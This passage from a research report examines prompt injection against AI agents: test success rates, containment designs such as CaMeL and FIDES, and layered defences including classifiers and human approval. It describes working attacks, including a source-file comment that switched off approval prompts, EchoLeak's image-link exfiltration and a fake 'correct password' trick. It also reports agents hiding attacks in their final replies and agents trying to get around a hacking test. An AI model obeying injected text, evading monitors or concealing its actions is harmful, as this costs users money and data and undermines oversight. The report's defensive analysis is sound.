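| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 with probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 | Anthropic |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 alone | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 | Anthropic |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 | Anthropic |

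For the separate coding, computer and browser tests, the one-attempt column gives the average over all attempts. The Claude figures are for models that reason before they answer.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable, because the tests and the safeguards differed. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on Anthropic's selection and 27.0% on OpenAI's, so OpenAI's test was probably harder. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

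In the computer-use test, Shade succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 alone, an average of 0.54%. All the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. The average would be badly misleading for a company whose agent does work like that scenario.

Google publishes much less. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents up to May 2026 and found no injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. OpenAI had published a single test, based on known attacks, for GPT-5.5. Outside tests provide some of the missing results. In the replay of contest attacks, Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time. On another benchmark, Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists rates of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are weaker evidence than the contest because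 a leaderboard gives little detail about how the tests were run.

### Whether rates have fallen

Only results from the same test can show a trend, and most of these show newer models being hijacked less often. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than a third as often against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. The replayed contest attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time, almost three times the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

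The longest decline in attack success is in computer use. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Since 11 of 14 is 78.6%, Anthropic was probably using 14 scenarios, as it did later. The attacker succeeded in seven of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in one of 14 against Opus 5. Anthropic may have changed the scenarios or the attacker between tests, but the drop is large.

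Progress has been uneven, though. On Anthropic's selection of Gray Swan attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol was hijacked within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, hardly better than GPT-5.5 at 20.8%. Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, failed 43.9% of the time. A good result in one setting also doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed only 2.6% of the time on the Gray Swan attacks, but in the browser test it failed in 29.7% of attempts when it had no safeguards.

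Some of the improvement may also be specific to the tests. Gray Swan shares successful attacks with the developers of the affected models, and a model trained on those attacks will do better against similar ones but may not resist new kinds. OpenAI's own tests have the same problem, because OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red in training Astra and then tested Astra with GPT-Red evaluations. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement against GPT-Red, but it doesn't show how Astra would fare against a very different attacker.

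How often a model is hijacked can vary widely between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in only 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. OpenAI later tested the model on a simulated message board where other agents had supposedly left instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the rate isn't typical of ordinary use. But the instructions were untrusted content like any other, and Sol's low failure rate against GPT-Red was no indication that it would follow them so often.

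The decline is still too large and widespread to dismiss as the result of developers training their models for these tests. It appears in coding, browser use and computer use, in agents from at least three developers, and outsiders wrote some of the attacks.

### Whether any rate has stayed near zero

Several tests have ended with no successful attack. None of 1,290 attempts in the browser succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, failed in all 720 of its attempts against auto mode.

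Zero successes can't prove a rate of zero. The 1,290 browser attempts were 10 tries at each of 129 scenarios, and tries at the same scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. If the scenarios are a fair sample of what agents meet, then by the usual statistical rule of thumb, up to about 2% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't say whether the testers revised their attacks against auto mode itself or only against the model.

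The most independent case is Irarrázaval's public challenge, in which all 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of his email assistant failed. Participants could try any attack they liked, rather than ones chosen by a developer. Other results for the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, still support Willison's caution about relying on it. Opus 4.6 also resisted all 200 attempts in Anthropic's coding test, but when it operated a computer, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The challenge showed that one assistant could protect one secret in email, a narrower task than most agents have.

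The perfect coding result did not last either. In the coding test that Anthropic reported in July, Opus 4.8, a later model, failed in 7.03% of attempts, or 17.44% when it answered without reasoning first. Either the newer test was harder or the newer model was worse. Either way, a company that relied on the earlier result of zero failures would have underestimated the risk.

On at least one task, a current model has faced thousands of attempts by outsiders without being hijacked once, but no model has done so across all the settings in which people use agents. The tests with the lowest hijacking rates mostly involve commands that conflict with the user's wishes. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead let an attacker revise plausible claims of permission, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, though against an older model and for a mild kind of harm.

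### From tests to real losses

Nobody lost money in these tests. In the contest, for example, the agents worked with simulated tools and web pages, and participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability that an attack would succeed against a system in use.

Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on real products. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of them, many by Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who later broke through auto mode. These demonstrations prove that a product is vulnerable, but not that a criminal has exploited it or that anyone has suffered a loss.

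Confirmed harm is much harder to find. Recorded incidents alone wouldn't have put prompt injection in OWASP's top ten for 2026.

Many serious incidents involving agents have causes other than prompt injection, so counting every case of an agent doing damage would exaggerate the harm from injection. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI traces that incident to very difficult problems in a hacking test, which the agents tried to get around.

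Victims may also fail to notice that an agent has been hijacked. In the contest, when Opus 4.5 carried out a harmful action, its final reply hid the attack and met the scenario's other requirements about 24% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 53%. Users could read the full record of what the agent did, but such records are long and few people will. An unknown number of thefts of private data could have gone undetected this way.

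This explanation works less well for financial losses. An agent's reply can conceal a fraudulent refund, but the payment still appears in the company's accounts, and someone will eventually ask about a large one. Few such cases have come to light, so large losses of this kind are probably rare so far.

The low number of losses could be because attacks seldom succeed, few criminals try, or companies have given agents little to steal. Developers' confirmation requests and companies' own restrictions keep many agents away from large payments. Few losses under these restrictions can't show that removing them would be safe.

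Test rates can't fill this gap. As Anthropic points out, the attackers in its tests could practise on the exact scenarios and try many times, whereas real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent and risk discovery with each attempt. But a single text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, so an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Estimating the refund assistant's losses would require knowing how many hostile emails it receives, which no benchmark measures.

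Tests on products as people use them would help somewhat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model by the company Reflection, says Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times in 2026 and has organised a three-week competition with large prizes for attacks on commercial agents. A successful attack in that competition would still be a demonstration, but it would have to get past the whole product and not just the model.

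The comparison with the clerk also remains open because AgentDojo, the Gray Swan contests and the developers' tests measure how often models fail, without testing people on the same emails. Office workers would presumably ignore most of the crude commands that still work on weaker models. But these figures can't show whether those workers would resist a forged approval better than a model that fails once in several hundred attempts.

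## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A company that can't rule out a hijacking can still limit in advance what a hijacked assistant can do. The crudest way is to take away its payment tool, but then it can't pay refunds. The argument's second premise is that nobody can contain a fooled agent without removing the abilities that made it useful. Since 2023, researchers have designed agents on the assumption that some text will fool the model, and the refund task illustrates what such an agent can still do.

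*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six of these designs. They are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent built to do anything a user asks can be reliably protected while it runs on current language models, so their designs give up some kinds of task to protect the rest.

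### Choosing the actions before reading the email

In the strictest design, the model only translates the user's request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results. The employee writes "deal with this morning's refund claims", and the model picks an action the company programmed in advance, such as paying every claim the expense system lists as approved. Emails can't hijack this assistant because it never reads them. But that also means it can't answer a claimant's question or notice that a receipt is missing.

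A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any emails. For the refunds, the plan might be to open the inbox and then pay the amount given in the email into the account given there. If an email contains an instruction to forward the company's private files, the agent can't follow it, because the plan has no such call. But the email can still change what goes into the planned calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the content of that message but not who receives it. The refund plan is riskier because the email also supplies the bank account, so a thief can direct the payment to their own account without any extra calls.

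A company can also use a map-reduce design to stop one hostile email from affecting how its assistant handles the others. A separate model without tools reads each email and answers only a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email contains a refund claim. Ordinary software or another model then works with the answers. An attacker can still get their own email wrongly counted as a claim.

### Two models and a program

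Willison proposed a more general design in 2023. A privileged model takes the employee's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes material between them and stores the untrusted parts under names. A refund would go like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the claimant's email, and the orchestrator stores it as EMAIL.
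2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the amount and the bank account in EMAIL.
3. The orchestrator stores the answers as AMOUNT and ACCOUNT. The privileged model learns only that they exist.
4. The privileged model writes a call to pay AMOUNT into ACCOUNT.
5. The orchestrator replaces the names with the stored values and makes the payment.

The email may hijack the quarantined model, but that model has no tools to misuse, and the privileged model never reads anything that could hijack it. However, ACCOUNT may still contain the thief's account number.

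CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, adds a check on such values. Its privileged model writes the whole task as a program before any untrusted text arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a system based on CaMeL, explains that an interpreter runs this program and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's policies. For the refunds, one policy might forbid payments to a bank account that came from an email. The interpreter would then stop the program before it paid the thief. It would also block payment to an honest claimant until the company gave the program another way to find the account.

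Writing the program first also makes more work for developers. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding what to do with it. CaMeL's program has to process the output before any model has read it, so developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed these descriptions to complete a reasonable share of tasks, but calls writing them a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

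### How labels block a payment

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft. Its model chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing a whole program first. FIDES uses information-flow control, a method from conventional computer security. Software labels all data by how trustworthy and secret it is, carries the labels through every step, and blocks any tool call whose labels break a rule.

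In the simplest version, the trust label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data. The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels when the agent derives something from both pieces of data:

T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Cem} ⊔ {Ben, Cem, Dora} = {Ben, Cem}

Anything that derives partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and a person may read a result only if they may read everything that went into it. Costa and colleagues then give two basic policies for tool calls:

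- The agent may take a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and all the details of the call are trusted.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose the employee's request is labelled T and the assistant opens the refund email, which is labelled U. In an ordinary agent, the email joins the rest of the context, so the context's label becomes T ⊔ U = U. The model acts on the email and proposes a call to pay €80 into the claimant's account. A model's output gets the label of its context, so the call, the amount and the account are all labelled U. The payment tool requires T, so the software blocks the call. It does so regardless of how the email is worded or how strongly it influences the model, and even if the claim is genuine.

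FIDES keeps the context trusted for longer by replacing untrusted data with variable names, much like Willison's orchestrator. The model can then decide to make a payment without having read the email, so the decision is labeled T. But the amount and the account still come from the email, so the combined label, T ⊔ U ⊔ U, is U, and the software refuses this call as well. A company could relax the policy for less dangerous tools, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a messaging tool but allowing untrusted text.

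To let honest claims through, the company has to reduce how much the email decides. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a list, and add this restriction to the label. The company may accept such an answer in a consequential action because it carries so little information. The refund assistant could then work as follows:

1. It gets the numbers of all approved and unpaid claims from the expense system, say 1041, 1042 and 1043. The list is trusted because claimants can't edit it.
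2. The quarantined model reads the email and answers with one of these numbers or "none".
3. The assistant calls the payment tool with this number and nothing else.
4. The payment software takes the amount and the bank account from the company's own records.

At worst, a hostile email can get the company to pay an approved claim to the person it owes. The assistant still reads email and pays refunds without asking anyone, so this design is a counterexample to the second premise. The assistant hardly needs the email for payments, since the company could simply pay every approved claim, but it can also use the email to answer the claimant's questions. The secrecy label limits what it can put in the answer. If the model has drawn on a salary file that only payroll may read, the software blocks it from sending the result to the claimant.

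### What the designs take for granted

These protections depend on correct labels and policies. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. If an attacker can write a tool's description, the software will treat that description as trusted. A company can also mislabel its own data. For example, it might label a calendar as trusted even though outsiders can add invitations to it. Labels also don't help when the model misinterprets the employee's request.

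Even with correct labels, FIDES stops only direct leaks. An injection could get an agent to send one harmless message if a salary is above €50,000 and a different one if it isn't. Neither message contains the salary, but the recipient can tell from which one arrives whether it is above €50,000. Costa and colleagues decided not to block leaks like this, because doing so would stop an agent that had read anything secret from using almost every tool with effects that outsiders can see.

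An agent often has to reveal some information to outsiders. For example, an assistant might tell anyone who asks for a meeting when its user is free, so a rule that outsiders must never learn anything about the calendar would make it useless. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if no injection can make it reveal anything that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal in response to some email. An injection that makes the assistant send its user's free times doesn't violate this definition, because an attacker could have got them by asking for a meeting. But the assistant isn't secure if an injection can make it add a password reset code, because the reference agent wouldn't reveal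 the code in response to any email.

This definition can be surprisingly lenient. Suppose an assistant's plan is to tell people whether they have guessed a secret number correctly. An injection that makes it reveal the number still satisfies the definition, because for any two possible numbers there is a guess whose answer would distinguish them. Dongol points this out and offers a stricter definition that the injection fails.

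### Why tools have to go before the email arrives

Dongol proves that a simple restriction is enough for security in this sense. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. The result holds for any plan, however susceptible the model is to injection. The proof assumes that each injection can cause only one tool call at a time, that the moment when the model follows it doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages and their order but not their exact timing. Dongol verified the proofs with Isabelle, a proof checker.

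The timing of the restriction matters because a model can obey an instruction at any point after reading it. Suppose an assistant must read a stranger's email and a salary file, and its plan includes a command to switch off its messaging tool.

- If it reads the email, then the salary file, and then switches off messaging, an injection can send out the salaries just before the switch.
- If it reads the email, switches off messaging and then reads the salary file, the salaries are safe. But between the email and the switch, an injection can send out anything the assistant remembers from earlier work.
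- If it switches off messaging before it opens the email, the injection never has a chance to use the tool.

Giving the tool back later is also dangerous if the email is still in the model's context, because the injection can then make the model use it. An assistant that handles one email after another therefore has to start each email with a fresh context.

The refund assistant can't work under this restriction as it stands, because it has to pay after reading the email. Dongol's definition doesn't capture this loss, because the reference agent also loses the payment tool. Software that blocked every tool call would also count as secure. Dongol therefore says developers must test separately whether an agent can still do its job.

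The employee could instead approve the payment after the assistant has read the email, but the approval has to cover the exact call. If the employee only approves the next use of the payment tool, an injection can use up that approval first, and the software will then block the payment the employee meant to approve.

The proof also leaves out most ordinary agents. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along, because without a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, the proof has no reference agent for comparison. He also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

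### Hijacking without a leak

An agent can do serious damage without revealing any secrets. In 2025, researchers found that a comment in a source file could make GitHub Copilot's coding agent turn off its approval prompts and then run a command. The reported command only opened a calculator, so it revealed no secrets and did not violate Dongol's first definition.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) covers such cases by applying the same comparison to an agent's actions. The agent has relative integrity if an attacker can make it do only what the reference agent might also do, given the same trusted inputs. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice also tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000, obeying breaks relative integrity, because the reference agent makes only one payment. Obeying an instruction in the invoice to delete Bob's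 email afterwards would also break relative integrity.

Taking tools away once the agent first reads untrusted content also secures relative integrity, but it blocks legitimate payments along with fraudulent ones. Dongol works through a banking task from AgentDojo in which a bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker as well. Removing the payment tool after the agent reads the bill blocks both payments. Restricting payments to a list of the user's regular billers works better because the agent can still pay the bill but can't pay anyone who isn't on the list. The restriction still can't prevent a second payment to a listed company.

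The companion paper therefore covers hijackings that leak nothing, but not agents that have no fixed plan. Its verdicts apply to simplified models of the published attacks, so they can't establish that a product is safe.

### When the permitted call has a false value

According to Dongol, if the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, the agent can obey it without breaking relative integrity. The reference agent would also have paid Mallory if her name had been in the payee field, so the attacker gained nothing by adding an instruction. The flaw is in the plan, which pays whoever is named on the invoice, and Dongol says that such weaknesses have to be fixed there.

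The same is true of the refund email. An assistant whose plan is to pay anyone who claims to have approval can have perfect relative integrity and still pay the thief €80. Containment restricts which calls the agent can make and where their details may come from, but it can't ensure that a claim is true. The trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved therefore still applies when the plan relies on a claim the agent can't check.

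It also matters which part of the system checks access codes. In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with a prompt and an access code, one attacker typed the words "correct password" in square brackets. The model let the attacker into 43 accounts, which had 36 different codes between them. Dongol selected these accounts as examples, so they don't show how often the trick works. To prevent this, the model can find the code in the message, and a single line of ordinary software can compare it with the right one.

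### How many tasks the agent can still complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a fixed attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools. An ordinary agent without label checks carried out the attacker's task 152 times. With the checks on, neither this agent nor FIDES ever did. AgentDojo's scoring software still recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected the recorded successes by hand and ruled them out. Some were calls that the policy had blocked, and others were actions that the policy allowed. A few attacks had only altered the agent's text, which is a real manipulation but not one that the policies were meant to stop.

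Fixed attacks had near-zero success rates against many other defences until someone adapted the attacks to them. The zero for FIDES is more trustworthy because the software decides by the label and doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the email wouldn't help the attacker.

Agents completed far fewer tasks under these limits. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column gives the share of tasks that are data-dependent, meaning that the right next action depends on the content of the data.

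| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

When Costa and colleagues switched on the checks, the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four types fell from 84% to 42%, while FIDES averaged 50%. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that designs like FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Completion rates under attack would be a less reliable measure of this loss. As *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the bill the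 user wants to pay, so no agent could complete it.

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes. It mixed up the names of hidden data or opened untrusted data it didn't need, and then lost access to its tools. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Kolluri and colleagues reduced the loss further by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini, a later model, their agent completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. These models are all old now, and newer ones may well lose fewer tasks.

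Better models can't recover the whole loss, though. Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that most of the failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies exist to prevent.

### Why data-dependent tasks are the hard case

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent needs the same tool calls whatever the emails say, so it can plan them in advance and leave the reading to a quarantined model. An email could still corrupt the summary, for instance by getting the quarantined model to leave it empty, but it couldn't change who receives the summary.

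A data-dependent task can't work that way. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. If the emails stay hidden, the agent can't determine whether to create an event. If the agent opens them, its context becomes untrusted and it loses the calendar tool. FIDES can solve this by having the quarantined model return a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the agent creates the event without reading them. A hostile email can then put a false meeting in the calendar but can't do anything else.

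This works because the user named the only possible action in advance. FIDES could also offer the quarantined model a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. But someone has to write the list before the agent reads the email, and a hostile email could trigger any action on it. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the list would have to contain everything the agent can do and would give no protection.

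CaMeL is stricter than FIDES here. Its program can choose between branches that the planner wrote in advance, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't foresee. FIDES lets the model open the hidden text and continue with fewer tools. Sometimes the model can complete a task using only trusted data. One banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but hid the subject line, which an attacker could have written. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password.

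A user can also declare an email trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues describe a message listing ten tasks, each of which would normally need the user's approval. If the user endorses the whole message, the agent can do all ten after a single approval. This is convenient, but a user who overlooks a hostile task in the list has approved that too.

Containment can help an agent do its job when the task doesn't depend on untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues tested their contained agent on WASP, a set of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages where the user wants to post a comment or upvote a post. Attacks diverted the undefended agents from their task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The contained agents resisted every attack and never needed a person's approval. They also completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agents, because injected instructions no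 longer disrupted the planning model. With o4-mini on the Reddit pages, the contained agent completed 63.9% of tasks and the undefended one 36.1%. But the test covered only commenting and upvoting, which are unusually easy to plan in advance.

### Adoption by late 2026

So far, these designs seem to have influenced research more than products. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot relied on people to confirm consequential actions. In Visual Studio Code, for example, Copilot could read without asking but needed the user's approval for other tool calls. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. Users in this mode have fewer calls to approve, but the classifier that replaces their approval can't guarantee that it will block every bad call.

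Developers have adopted narrower restrictions after particular attacks. Since version 1.104 of Visual Studio Code, the agent must ask before editing the workspace's settings files, so an injection can no longer quietly switch off the approval prompts. The EchoLeak attack used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot put private data into an image's web address, and the user's software then fetched the image. Microsoft has reportedly responded by removing embedded images from external emails.

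To use the more general designs, a company has to label the data in every mailbox, folder and database that the agent uses and write a policy for every tool. Quarantined models add steps that take time and computing power, although Costa and colleagues hadn't tried to make FIDES efficient. A security proof can also make an agent look better than it is. When Dongol modelled a two-model agent with tags like CaMeL's, the agent was secure only because the software refused every reply containing private data, including the one the user wanted. In CaMeL's normal mode, an attacker could still learn something from which branch of the program ran. CaMeL also has a strict mode to close this channel, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

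### Where the second premise still holds

At least 90% of AgentDojo's office and travel tasks don't depend on untrusted data, and a contained agent could in principle complete all of them. Current contained agents fail at many, but an assistant that completes 59% of its office tasks and strictly limits what any email can make it do is still useful. The second premise is therefore false as a claim about all agents and tasks.

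If an assistant is told to go through an inbox and do whatever needs doing, its actions have to depend on the content of the emails. Any rule that removes this dependence also prevents the assistant from doing the job. A company could limit the assistant to the twenty most common requests, but it would then do less than the company wanted.

The premise also holds when a detail that the action needs appears only in the untrusted text. Suppose a new supplier emails its first invoice, and the company has no record of the supplier's bank account. Software can label the account number as coming from an email and block the payment for that reason, but no label can show whether the number belongs to the supplier. Someone has to phone the supplier, or the company has to keep such payments small enough that it can afford to lose a few.

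## Layered defences and the risk that remains

Whether a company can afford to lose a few payments depends on how often its defences fail and how much each failure costs. The argument's third premise is that for some actions the remaining risk is too high to accept. Testing this premise requires looking at a company's defences together, since few companies would rely on just one.

Engineers call this approach defence in depth. They expect each defence to fail sometimes, so they add others to stop a single failure from causing harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where safety depends on reliable plants, surveillance and emergency plans.

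### What each layer can miss

The refund assistant could have seven layers:

| Layer | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input detector | Scans each email before the model reads it | Injections worded like ordinary office mail |
| Trained resistance | Makes the model less likely to obey an email | New kinds of attack, and false claims it can't check |
| Action check | Compares each tool call with fixed rules or the user's request | Harmful calls that look like part of the job |
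| Human approval | Lets a person refuse a call | Calls the person approves out of habit or can't judge |
| Spending limit | Blocks payments above a set amount or total | Fraud below the limit, and harm other than lost money |
| Monitoring | Looks for unusual activity in the logs | Damage that happens before anyone responds |
| Reversal | Gets the money back afterwards | Money the thief has already moved, and leaked data |

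Detectors, training, action checks and approval make an attack less likely to succeed. Spending limits, monitoring and reversal mostly make a success less expensive.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how two of these layers work together in a coding agent. The probe adds a warning to any tool output that looks like an injection, and the classifier, another language model, then judges each risky tool call. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the files or web pages the agent has read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never receives the file, so the instruction can't persuade it to allow the call. It judges only the attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block the call.

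Because of this blindness, the classifier often can't identify where the details of a call came from. If an assistant proposed to pay a bank account, such a classifier might be unable to determine whether the account number came from payroll or from a stranger.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, and it missed 5.7% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions without any attacker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A stricter version missed 1.8% of the artificial attempts, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, compared with 0.4% for the original.

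Even an imperfect check can prevent many injections from succeeding. When Trajectory Labs tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tool Codex, injections succeeded 19.03% of the time with no restrictions and 5.83% with automatic review of the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT has a further layer, called Safe Url, for attacks that get past the model's training. Safe Url tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

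### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same attacks get past every layer, the combined miss rate is still 10%, and the two extra layers add nothing. An attacker who learns which attacks get through can send only those, and almost every attempt will succeed.

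*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks of layered defences that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". For two layers that judge the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the combined miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the individual layers, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1% when the failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when the layers always fail together (ρ = 1).

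*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such correlations between action checks on 560 agent actions that a good check should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. A list of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for suspicious patterns missed 13.4% on its own. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, almost exactly the share expected if their failures were independent.

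A crude check can therefore add more than a second good judge if it works differently. How well a layer performs alone is a poor guide to what it adds to the others. When Yang used a version of the rules that included extra rules for cloud services, the miss rate of the rules alone fell by a fifth, but the rules and three judges together caught no more harmful actions than before.

Despite these results, a company that adds a list of rules still faces risk. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set of cases they weren't written for. Nobody was trying to get past the checks, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

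Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker, but they studied jailbreaks of Vicuna-7B, a small older model, rather than injections of agents. They put six safeguards around the model. An automated attacker succeeded 57.3% of the time against the full stack, compared with 64.7% against the best single safeguard. Separate tests of each safeguard had suggested that the stack would hold the rate to 47.3%. Two of the safeguards blocked none of 800 hostile prompts and so did nothing against this attacker. A seventh safeguard, a separate guard model, let through only 3% of the attacks, but a different kind of attack got past it 19% of the time.

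The percentages don't apply to a modern agent, but a company that calculates its protection from tests of separate layers could make the same mistake. Willison describes an attack that might get past several of an agent's layers for the same reason. A software package comes with instructions to download some files with a particular tool before running the tests, and that tool steals data. Programmers routinely download tools and run tests, so a detector and an action check may both miss the attack.

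### How well people catch a harmful action

A check can also pass doubtful cases to a person, as one of Yang's judges often did. That judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if every referral counted as a catch, but 9.8% if referrals counted as misses. The rate a company should expect depends on what the person does with the referrals.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode alone would have missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, or 11.0%. Having the testers review every command as well would have caught only six of those, leaving 110, or 10.4%. The extra review would have added a great many interruptions and almost no safety.

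Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify giving users fewer permission prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. In actual use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. Many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but they do show that people don't approve everything out of habit. They may pay more attention to one decision about a whole task than to each of many requests to run a command.

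A person who pays attention can still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed basic automatic checks. The participants knew these checks were incomplete, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

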